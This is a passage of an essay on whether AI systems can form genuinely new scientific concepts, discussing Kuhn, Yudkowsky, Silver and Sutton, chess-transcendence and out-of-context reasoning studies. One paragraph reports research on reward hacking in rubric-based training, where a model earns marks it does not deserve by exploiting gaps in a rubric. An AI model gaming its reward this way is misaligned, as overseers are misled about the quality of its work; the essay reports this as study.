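To explain why this matters, Roitblat draws on the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who described well-structured problems as those with a definite test for a solution and defined sets of possible states and moves. Chess became such a problem for computers once somebody thought of treating it as a tree of moves. Climate change is not well structured, because people have to decide whether the task is to remove carbon from the air, to emit less of it or to protect places like Venice from its effects. Similarly, anyone who knows school algebra can calculate with E = mc², but Einstein had to think of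 mass and energy in a new way to formulate it.

Roitblat thinks that adjusting parameters is least useful for insight problems, which people solve by seeing the whole problem differently. One example is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. A solver could try arrangements one by one, but even the full board has nearly 13 million. It is quicker to notice that every domino covers one black and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can cover it.

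A reward for covering squares would not lead a system to this argument. The system could easily place 30 dominoes, which cover 97% of the board, and the high score would make a full covering look close when none exists. A system that kept trying to cover the last two squares would rearrange dominoes forever.

People can design a better reward, though, by asking for a proof that a covering does or doesn't exist and scoring it with a proof checker. The colouring argument would then earn the full reward, even though the criterion doesn't involve colour. The system would still have to find the argument, and Roitblat thought that models could only report insights that people had already written down. An AI system contradicted this view in May 2026 by refuting an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil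 Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on existing literature.

### When the standard changes with the theory

The proof checker helps only if people have asked a good question. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists' questions and standards belong to a paradigm, a shared body of theory and standard examples of solved problems. He thought most research solves puzzles that arise within the paradigm. Results that don't fit can pile up until some scientists look for an alternative. If they succeed, the new paradigm brings different standards for what a good theory must explain.

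Kuhn gives an example from eighteenth-century chemistry. Many chemists believed that metals contained phlogiston, a substance that escaped when things burned, and that ores lacked it. This explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory did not explain the resemblance, and chemists eventually stopped demanding an explanation. If somebody in 1770 had trained a machine to explain the shared qualities of metals, switching to Lavoisier's theory would have lowered its score.

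This is a worse problem for a learning system than the one Zahavy describes, because the existing measure of success would have given the machine of 1770 a reason to discard the oxygen theory. General relativity did better than Newton's theory on the measure already in use, so a system that somehow reached it would have had a reason to keep it.

Still, some of the old standards favored Lavoisier, whose theory explained why metals gain weight when they burn. Kuhn himself later listed five qualities scientists look for in theories across paradigms: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought scientists could disagree about how to apply and weigh them. A success criterion built from such qualities would depend much less on the paradigm than a list of facts about metals would, but someone would have to decide how much each quality counts.

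People learn nearly all their frames from other people by building on simpler concepts they already have, much like a model trained on text. New frames often arise when somebody redefines a basic concept in an old one, as Einstein did with time, so they are hard to plan for. A programmer can list the legal moves in chess, but nobody in 1900 could have listed the candidate theories of gravity, because some required terms that physicists did not yet have. However, a programmer could have let a machine define its own terms without knowing which ones it would need.

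Human standards also affect which systems researchers build. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that every benchmark contains a theory of the ability it measures. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. Kalaitzidis thinks that AI researchers who build systems to do well on a benchmark also start to define the ability by that benchmark, and lose sight of whatever it left out. He calls the result a "structural ceiling". Researchers limited by this ceiling would respond to failure with more data and longer training, when they need a different idea of what they are trying to build.

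Kalaitzidis's main example is a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik (2026) for machines that learn on their own. They criticize current systems for learning almost nothing after deployment. Two of their tests compare a system with people, one by the number of attempts needed to learn a new task and the other by the hours of exposure needed to acquire language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match the human figures through brute-force training, without learning the way the proposal describes. He suggests cutting off the feedback from a system's surroundings to see whether its learning changes.

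How a system learns matters little to whether it can learn new concepts, because a concept only has to work on new cases. The ceiling matters more, but Kalaitzidis's audit covers a single proposal and doesn't identify any promising system that researchers abandoned because of a bad benchmark. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) come closer to such evidence in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* Human physics moved from predicting patterns, through laws like Kepler's, to general principles. They observe that the most visible AI work in physics has gone the other way, from programs that searched for equations to powerful predictors that give no clear theoretical understanding, such as AlphaFold for protein structures and GraphCast for weather. Rewarding accurate prediction could explain this trend, but so could the usefulness of good forecasts and the difficulty of finding theories.

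Researchers can also notice when a measure of success has become limiting. OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and ARC Prize later built a test in which players must discover the goal themselves. A defender of the criterion argument could fairly reply that people made this change. But that reply concerns who revises the standard, and a system might learn new concepts long before anyone needs to revise it.

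### Stating a goal without knowing the solution

The main weakness of the criterion argument is that it confuses the concepts needed to state a test with the concepts needed to pass it. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand the claim, but the proof Andrew Wiles completed in 1994 uses elliptic curves and modular forms, which belong to branches of mathematics that did not exist in Fermat's day. Mathematicians had to develop new concepts to prove a claim that had not changed in more than 350 years.

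The same can happen in training. The rule "+1 for checkmate" rewards a network for winning, whether or not the concepts it uses appear in the rules of chess. If the only way to win more games is to recognise a pattern that no player has noticed, training will favour a network that recognises it. The criterion argument therefore fails as a general claim about concepts. It still applies where a better concept would not raise the score, as with the oxygen theory in 1770. Even where a better concept would raise the score, a system may not find it in practice.

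Some criteria, such as "predict everything", are also so broad that they exclude very little. Newton's physics makes almost no errors on the planets, but it makes large ones on the satellites of the Global Positioning System. Their clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, enough time for light to travel 11 kilometres. A learner scored on predicting those clocks would have had the error signal that Einstein lacked, even though the criterion didn't mention curved space. Those data did not exist in 1907, so the data limited what could be learned more than the measure did.

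People still decide what to record, and a learner given only planetary positions makes no predictions about clocks that could turn out to be wrong. Good predictions also don't guarantee good theories. Zahavy cites an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which models fitted their data without capturing the underlying structure.

Provability is another broad criterion. Lean accepts a valid proof about any object that its user can define, including objects that no mathematician has thought of. It also accepts a proof that 2 + 3 = 5, then one that 2 + 4 = 6, and so on. A system rewarded only for proving things could therefore increase its score without limit and never produce an interesting idea. A broader criterion rules out fewer concepts but gives less help in choosing among them.

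Evolution, not human choice, set the criterion that shaped human minds. It favoured people who left more surviving descendants, and understanding curved space did not help our ancestors do that. Yet people were able to invent general relativity with the brains that evolved. A selection process can therefore produce a mind that forms concepts far removed from the selection criterion.

A learner's training depends on which behaviour the criterion rewards, whether or not anybody wrote the criterion down, so evolution had a frame even though nobody stated its criterion. A defender of the argument could better reply that evolution gave people curiosity and the ability to adopt new goals, and that a chess network has neither. Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller with fixed rules for when to explore, plan and act, which they compare to something fixed by evolution. Kalaitzidis objects that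 such a controller couldn't revise its own rules. If people have fixed drives of this kind, those drives haven't stopped them from changing their scientific standards, though a machine would need similar flexibility.

### Rewarding better descriptions

Curiosity can itself be a success criterion. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learner whenever it finds a shorter description of what it has observed:

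reward = C_old(h) − C_new(h)

h is everything the learner has observed so far, and C is the number of bits it needs to store h, measured before and after an improvement in its methods. The learner gets no reward for random noise, because no method can shorten it, or for a familiar scene, because its description is already short. It gets the most reward by looking for observations with patterns it can find but has not yet found. It therefore chooses its own questions to some extent, which is one of the contributions Roitblat assigns to people.

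*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) quotes Einstein as saying that theory should make its basic elements "as simple and as few as possible" while accounting for every observation. It also reports that a machine learning system recovered correct textbook theories from data. People already knew those theories, so the result is evidence that machines can learn physical concepts from data, but not that they can learn new ones.

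Zahavy rejects Schmidhuber's compression proposal as an account of general relativity, arguing that Einstein had almost no unexplained data to compress. Einstein could be said to have compressed the theory instead, by replacing separate laws of inertia and gravity with one, but Zahavy replies that this simplicity became visible only at the end. Einstein had to work through unfamiliar geometry and equations he later abandoned, so a system built to find shorter descriptions might have kept Newton's theory and added a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit.

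By a rough count, he is right if Mercury's orbit is the only evidence. A loss of 231 corresponds to 333 bits, and stating Vulcan's mass and distance might take 20, so the patch saves more than 300. General relativity doesn't need those 20 bits, but a program that calculates with curved space is much more than 20 bits longer than one for Newton's law. The balance changes as observations accumulate, because starlight, satellite clocks and colliding black holes would each require another patch to Newton's law but wouldn't lengthen Einstein's equations.

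His point about the path is weaker, because it applies only to a learner that must improve at every step. AlphaZero got its reward only at the end of a game, and it learned to give up material for an advantage that appeared many moves later. A system could likewise pursue a theory that makes its descriptions longer for a while. Einstein took eight years to get from his first idea to the final equations, and in 1913 his theory was much more complicated than Newton's. A machine would need some way to judge which complicated theories are worth pursuing for that long.

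Researchers have begun to write such preferences down. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) encodes parts of Einstein's style and taste as explicit rules and biases, to help build assistants that help physicists form concepts. This suggests that people can state at least part of a scientist's taste. But Einstein's taste is easier to describe now that physicists know where it led, and a rule drawn from his successes might not have distinguished him in 1907 from people with elegant but mistaken theories. According to 张, Mullainathan also wants to score AI systems on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as on their predictions.

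### World models and the Einstein test

Zahavy does not think the jump is beyond machines in general. He attributes it to manipulative abduction, in which a thinker experiments on an imagined situation. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, and Zahavy believes Einstein relied on the remembered sensation of weight. Language models lack such sensations, so Zahavy proposes adding world models, networks that simulate physical surroundings. He prefers systems like DeepMind's Genie, whose users can act inside the simulation, to models that only generate video. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, a machine would have to be able to cut the simulated elevator's cable and see what happens.

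A simulator of this kind could show a machine that objects in a falling elevator float, but it would be less useful for Einstein's next step, which was to infer that gravity bends light. Light crosses an elevator 3 metres wide in ten billionths of a second and drops by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. Nobody has felt or seen this, and training on video would not lead a network to include it. Einstein inferred it from the equivalence principle, and Zahavy thinks language models may be able to reason in this way. Sensation may have helped Einstein find the principle, but many texts also describe falling and weightlessness, and Zahavy offers no experiment showing that these descriptions are insufficient. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences and says that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation.

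A more direct test, like the one for negative numbers, would use a model trained only on texts older than the discovery. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested a version with a cut-off date of 1911 and general relativity as the target. 张 describes two attempts at something similar. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, probably because some documents were misdated, so success by such a model would be hard to interpret.

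Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. When he described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, which Einstein proposed in 1905. The model did not develop the suggestion, and it failed in most other cases, often by imitating the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

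Zahavy's theory predicts this failure, but so does the simpler explanation that the model wasn't very capable. Hla gave the model the elevator thought experiment, which supplied much of the jump, and it still could not carry out the reasoning that Zahavy thinks a modern model could. Better evidence for Zahavy's theory would be a model that could derive general relativity from the equivalence principle but never proposed the principle itself in many attempts.

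## The argument that the limit lies in training methods and scale

Sceptics can explain the failures of Hla's model by saying that learning systems lack an ability, while optimists can say the model was weak. Optimists generally attribute a supposed limit of machine learning to one training method at one scale, but they disagree about the remedy. Some expect more text and computing power to be enough, some want systems that learn from the results of their own actions, and others think models still lack an ability people have.

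### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) says he thinks that predicting all the text on the internet can take more intelligence than the people who wrote it had. His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes.

Suppose one line of training text reads "8633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute on paper. A language model predicts text from left to right, so it has to predict 89 from 8633. If it can narrow the next number only to a two-digit prime, it has 21 candidates, and giving each the same probability produces a loss of ln 21, or about 3.0. A model that can factor 8633 brings the loss close to zero. The second prime is easier, because 8633 divided by 89 is 97. Training therefore rewards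 progress towards factoring, which the writer never had to do. If the writer had put the product last, the model would have needed only multiplication.

Much human writing puts the product first in this sense. Yudkowsky mentions the results sections of scientific papers, whose authors only had to record what happened. He also mentions mistakes, which people make without trying, although predicting a particular person's mistakes takes detailed knowledge of that person.

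*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example that Yudkowsky devised with Nate Soares. Doctors write case notes about a disease that nobody understands, recording, for instance, that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model that predicted such notes accurately would need something like a theory of the disease. This example bears more directly on new concepts than the example about primes does, since people have known how to factor numbers since antiquity.

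Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that the prediction task is harder than being a human. Several readers objected. One pointed out that the task of being a human isn't capped at human intelligence either, because cleverer people do better at it. Another distinguished what the loss rewards from what a particular network can learn, a distinction the primes illustrate. If each prime has 300 digits, a laptop can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no published method could factor the product in a lifetime on existing computers. A model guessing among all such primes would have a loss of about 684 on the first one, and the loss would probably stay there however much training rewarded lowering it.

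Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, that predicting text includes some tasks beyond human ability. This is enough to show that a model trained on text people wrote need not be limited to repeating them, but it doesn't establish how far beyond people a model will get.

### Learning from the results of actions

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, concede much of the data argument. They think imitating people can reproduce many human skills, but probably can't on its own produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They argue that new theorems and technologies are not in the existing data. Yudkowsky's example suggests an exception, because the doctors' notes could contain the evidence for a theory that no doctor had worked out.

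Silver and Sutton want systems to generate their own data by acting and observing the results. AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton are just as concerned with the source of the reward. If an expert reads a cake recipe and scores it, the system can never learn that an odd-looking recipe is better than the expert thinks. They call this an "impenetrable ceiling". If somebody bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted, the system can learn that the recipe is better. They call this second kind of reward grounded, because it measures a consequence. A grounded reward can still come from a person. A chess commentator's ratings of games for beauty are grounded if the aim is to please that commentator, but not if the aim is to win.

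Silver and Sutton imagine systems trained on the thought of earlier periods. Five thousand years ago, such a system might have explained a physical event in terms of spirits, and three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved on by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect a system that cannot do this to become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. But such testing is better at exposing bad theories than at suggesting good ones, so the argument is more convincing about spirits than about Einstein, who had no wrong prediction to lead him to the equivalence principle.

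They also have a partial answer to the criterion argument. A second network could turn a user's broad aim, such as getting fitter, into a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The network would change the combination if the user was unhappy with the results, so nobody would have to fix the criterion before training. People would still choose what to measure and judge the results, so their concepts would still shape the reward, though less rigidly.

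### Finding an answer and checking one

A rule that people can write may lead to answers they could not find, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. People can write a verifier without knowing any answer it will accept. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 is 8633, even without knowing how to factor.

Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so a system has to succeed occasionally before it has anything to learn from. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

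1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance is one in a billion, a thousand attempts give only about a one in a million chance. Guessing has practically no chance of finding the 300-digit primes, even though a verifier could check any guess at once. So a verifier able to check answers far beyond human reach may never be given one.

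Developers can make success more likely by starting with easier problems or by breaking a hard problem into parts that the verifier can check separately. Researchers still disagree about whether the training creates new abilities or only makes rare successes common. They study this by counting how many problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts (pass@k).

If ease of checking were all that mattered, AI should have sped up discovery wherever results are easy to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for such speedups in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, though METR wrote before the major proofs of that autumn.

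But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of progress in algorithms, several of which are very easy to check. For example, every new version of Stockfish plays 20,000 games against the same opponent, so anyone can see whether a change helped, yet the program has continued to improve by about 50 Elo points a year. Easy verification has therefore not been enough by itself to speed up public progress. Developers may have spent less on such problems, or the problems may suit language models badly. METR also suspects that AI companies keep some of their discoveries secret.

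### More scale or a new method

Yudkowsky's argument requires only a network large enough to keep reducing its loss, with no new kind of training. Others expect this approach to stop short of real discovery unless models gain some further ability. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), asked why models with so much knowledge had not made a major breakthrough, and suggested that they lacked two abilities.

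Language models usually lack two abilities that people have, continual learning and background thought. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so it doesn't learn from its work as a person does. Gwern compares frozen models to people with amnesia who can't form new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea. People also go on thinking when they have no task, and an idea about something they had long forgotten can come to them in the shower, whereas a language model works only when somebody prompts it.

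Gwern's proposed remedy, a "day-dreaming loop", is simple enough to program:

1. Pick two items at random from a large store of facts.
2. Have one model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have a second model score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the good ideas to the store, so that later rounds can build on them.

A store of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless. Gwern guesses, based on humans, that such a search could multiply the cost of running a model by up to twenty, and calls the extra cost a "daydreaming tax". Few customers would pay it for an occasional insight, but a company might, and could then train cheaper models on the results.

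The loop depends on checking being easier than finding, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. Its weak point is the second model, which judges the ideas. If nothing outside the system corrects that model, the search could fill the store with ideas that merely impress it, and Byrnes's worry about compounding errors would apply. Gwern sees this danger and asks whether ideas would need outside review before the system saves them. The loop would work best where a proof checker or an experiment could review the ideas, but many of the surprising connections Gwern hopes for would be hard to check that way.

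Events have since weakened the case that these abilities are necessary. AI systems made major discoveries in mathematics in 2026, even though in November of that year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models still lacked basic learning abilities. Systems can evidently solve famous problems without learning as people do, but continual learning may still matter for fields that take people years to build.

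Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the choice between scale and new methods makes little difference to when human-level AI will arrive. He grants the sceptics a missing breakthrough as big as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and estimates the wait by Lindy's Law. This rule of thumb says that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if the last breakthrough was a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

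t / (t + a)

The chance is one half when t equals a and one quarter when t is a third of a. The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 an equally large advance had a one-in-two chance of arriving within nine years and a one-in-four chance of arriving within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the corresponding periods are sixteen years and about five.

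These numbers are rough because the rule uses only the date of the last breakthrough. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning. He answers this sort of worry by saying that the field now has far more researchers and that AI will increasingly help them.

Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's Law, that companies have little reason to gamble on a new method while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, they would try alternatives that researchers had already proposed, using data centres they had already built. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and a successor could skip much of that. This makes a long delay less likely, provided that one of the proposals works. Someone who thinks no learning system can form new concepts would deny that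 any of them will, but Alexander is addressing people who expect a new method to succeed eventually.

### How opinion moved

In February 2025, Abram Demski asked readers of the forum LessWrong, *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* He was responding to Cole Wyeth, who had written that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. Demski had heard a rumour that a language model had suggested a change that fixed a failing step in a chemist's synthesis, and that the chemist could not find the idea published anywhere. He thought this plausible because a model that builds a picture of the world from scattered texts might infer things that none of them state.

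The readers' examples were modest. One was DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model wrote millions of programs and a checker kept the best. FunSearch found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid of 6,561, with no three in a line. Another reader objected that the model had only generated programs for a larger search. That is a fair description, but much of the later progress also came from generating candidates for a checker.

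Wyeth said in the discussion that proving any open mathematical conjecture not constructed for the purpose would count. AI met a very similar standard fifteen months later, when it refuted Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture. In between, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) still found it unclear whether models were showing intelligence or drawing on stored knowledge.

Patel's views changed more than most. In April 2025 he said that models had memorised nearly every known fact and, as far as he knew, had not "made a single new discovery". That July, according to the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of human-level general AI by 2040. Early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and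 the best experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason was mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but had since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects similar progress in AI research because it also has many results that are easy to measure, and because companies care more about whether a training recipe works than about why. The mathematician Daniel Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, also assumes that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all of mathematics.

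Patel's evidence is stronger for new results than for new concepts. He quotes *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026), in which the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. This is a reasonable answer about AI research, but the best experts in some fields invent concepts, so his forecast for every field assumes that automated AI research will supply any abilities AI still lacks.

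Other informed people are less convinced. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass human experts through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

### Fields without a cheap verifier

The best objection to this optimism is that games, proofs and programs are unusual in having quick tests for success. No such test can show whether a history is right about the causes of the French Revolution. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success in open-ended tasks as ambiguous and as having too many aspects for a single criterion to capture. METR makes a similar point about science, where researchers mostly judge one another's work qualitatively. Replying to Patel, Cindy Wu argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning fuzzy concepts into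 measures that a system can't game.

Patel responds that methods developed on checkable tasks often prove useful elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. These examples are good evidence that a training method can carry over to another field, but training in a field without a verifier still requires some source of reward.

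The skills seem to carry over less well. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models trained with a verifier and models trained with a reward model by testing their answers to open-ended requests. On the AlpacaEval 2 test, where a language model judges the answers, models trained with a verifier scored 29.9 after training on mathematics and only 35.1 after training on questions from many fields. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions from many fields, scored 30.3. Models trained with a reward model scored 34.3 after training on mathematics and 61.2 after training on ordinary chat requests. But a reward model usually stands in for human raters, so using one brings back the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. The test also measures how highly a language model rates an answer, so a low score doesn't mean that a model would be bad at discovery.

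A more direct reply is to use a rubric as a verifier. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric divides the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and a program combines the marks into a reward. The paper argues that such training can tolerate many wrong marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that rubrics and verifiers together worked better than either alone. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also uses rubrics to exploit the difference between finding an answer and checking it where no exact verifier exists.

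But a rubric contains only what its writers thought of. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges made it harder for a model to earn marks it didn't deserve, but could not make up for a rubric that left out important faults. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the version from before training. This illustrates the criterion argument on a small scale, since training improved the qualities people had written into the rubric at the expense of those they had left out.

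Silver and Sutton would look for the missing reward in measurable consequences in the world, such as crop yields, exam results and energy use. For new concepts, however, these consequences can take a very long time to appear. In a June 2026 interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. It can also take much longer. Apollonius of Perga worked out the theory of ellipses around 200 BC, and Johannes Kepler used them to describe the orbits of the planets in 1609, so a reward for usefulness in astronomy would have come eighteen centuries too late for Apollonius. When a concept's value lies in the further theorems it makes possible, a fast enough system could shorten the wait by trying to prove them itself, but it could not have discovered from geometry alone that Mars moves in an ellipse.

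## Can a model know more than the people who wrote its data?

Yudkowsky's list of primes shows that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, but it doesn't show that any network has acquired the extra skill. Several groups have looked for that skill by controlling the contents of a set of records and training models only to predict them, without a reward or a verifier.

### Beating every player in the data

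Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model trained on the games of weak chess players can beat all of them. They started with about a billion games from Lichess and trained three models, one on games by players rated below 1000, one below 1300 and one below 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character of a game written in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training text included the moves and the result, but no board, rules or ratings.

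The researchers rated each model on 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached around 1500, but the third model did not surpass its players. The first model's lead of nearly 500 points over the best players it learned from corresponds to an expected score of well over 90% against them.

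The two successes depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a program picks from the options a model has predicted. If the model gives option i the probability pᵢ, the program picks it with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 nothing changes. If three moves have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into 46%, 36% and 18%. At 0.001, the setting that gave the best results, the program plays the first move practically every time.

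Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that predicts its data perfectly can't outperform the best player in that data when the sampling temperature τ is 1. It plays each position as a randomly chosen player from the data would, so its average result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, it instead chooses each move by a vote among those players.

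Votes can be much more accurate than voters. Suppose 101 independent judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

where the sum runs from k = 51 to 101 and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges.

In chess the effect can be stronger, because wrong votes are spread over many moves. A single player might find the best move half the time and otherwise pick at random from 30 legal moves. A model that predicts this player perfectly gives the best move a probability of 52% and each of the others 1.7%, so at a low temperature it almost never makes a mistake. Players can also make up for one another's weaknesses. If one knows openings and another endgames, and each guesses elsewhere, a model trained on both still gives good moves the highest probability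 in both phases.

The measured gains fit this explanation. The model trained on players below 1000 chose Stockfish's top move 22.6% of the time at τ = 1 and 29.6% at the lowest temperature. Lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by much more in a few positions, probably those where a weak player is likely to blunder.

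Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because the players it learned from made less varied choices. They measured variety in positions that came up often, and found that it fell as the rating limit rose. Someone rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes a lot of random mistakes, but 1500 players also lack knowledge that 2000 players have, so there are some things hardly any of them get right.

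Combining people's judgments does not remove errors they all share. Suppose 101 judges share a false belief that makes them all wrong on a fifth of the questions, and each is independently right 75% of the time on the rest. Each judge scores 60%, while the majority scores 80%, and adding more judges will not help. A shared conceptual framework can produce such errors. Before Kepler, astronomers disagreed about the details of planetary motion, but nearly all of them modeled it with combinations of circles. Averaging their tables would have reduced their mistakes in observation and arithmetic, but the result would still have relied on circular motion.

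*Transcendence* therefore refutes the claim that a model can't outperform the people it learned from, but it gives little reason to expect new concepts. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of solutions a human expert could not devise. Their model did more than count votes, though. Almost every chess position after about move 15 is new, so the model usually had no earlier moves to count and had to predict from other positions what such players would tend to do.

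### Facts that no document states

Voting can only produce an answer that somebody has given. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn a fact that its training documents imply but never state. They wanted to know whether removing dangerous information from training data would keep a model from learning it.

In their main example, the researchers gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on 25,225 statements about how far and in which direction each coded city lay from known ones. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single statement would reveal the location, and added some noise to the distances.

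A distance from Sydney places the city somewhere on a circle. A distance from a second city usually narrows this to two points, and a third usually identifies the location. The model had to do something equivalent with statements presented one at a time. It learned to predict distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km, and it could then correctly answer what country City 50337 was in and what people ate there much more often than chance. None of its training examples included such questions, and it answered without any written reasoning. The researchers repeated the training ten times with different code names and got similar results.

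The model seems to have combined the evidence during training and stored the conclusion in its weights. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, it essentially failed, although they did not let it reason step by step.

Other tasks gave similar results. After training on individual coin flips, models could say whether a coin was biased. After training on pairs of numbers such as 19 and 6, they could write out the function that produced them (here, dividing by 3 and rounding down). But the models failed to learn some of the 19 functions tested, and Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both attempted.

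This is good evidence that a model can extract something from a set of documents that none of their authors wrote down, which is the idea behind the example of the doctors' case notes. The new knowledge was modest, though, because the model had already been trained on text about Paris and only had to identify it under another name. A person could have done the same with a globe and some string. With the case notes, the model would have to learn the concept of a disease that is not named or described anywhere in its data.

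### Orbits without gravity

Newton's idea of gravity was a discovery of that harder kind. Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Newton explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

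A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on ten million solar systems, each simulated using Newton's laws and written as a list of positions at regular intervals. It learned to predict the next position in the list. In solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then tested whether the network had learned something like force. They reasoned that a learner given only a few examples has to fill in the rest from its own assumptions, so a network that already used force to predict orbits should need very few examples to learn to report it. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the other 99% poorly.

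Next they fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model, which received the masses, distances and velocities directly, produced Newton's law every time.

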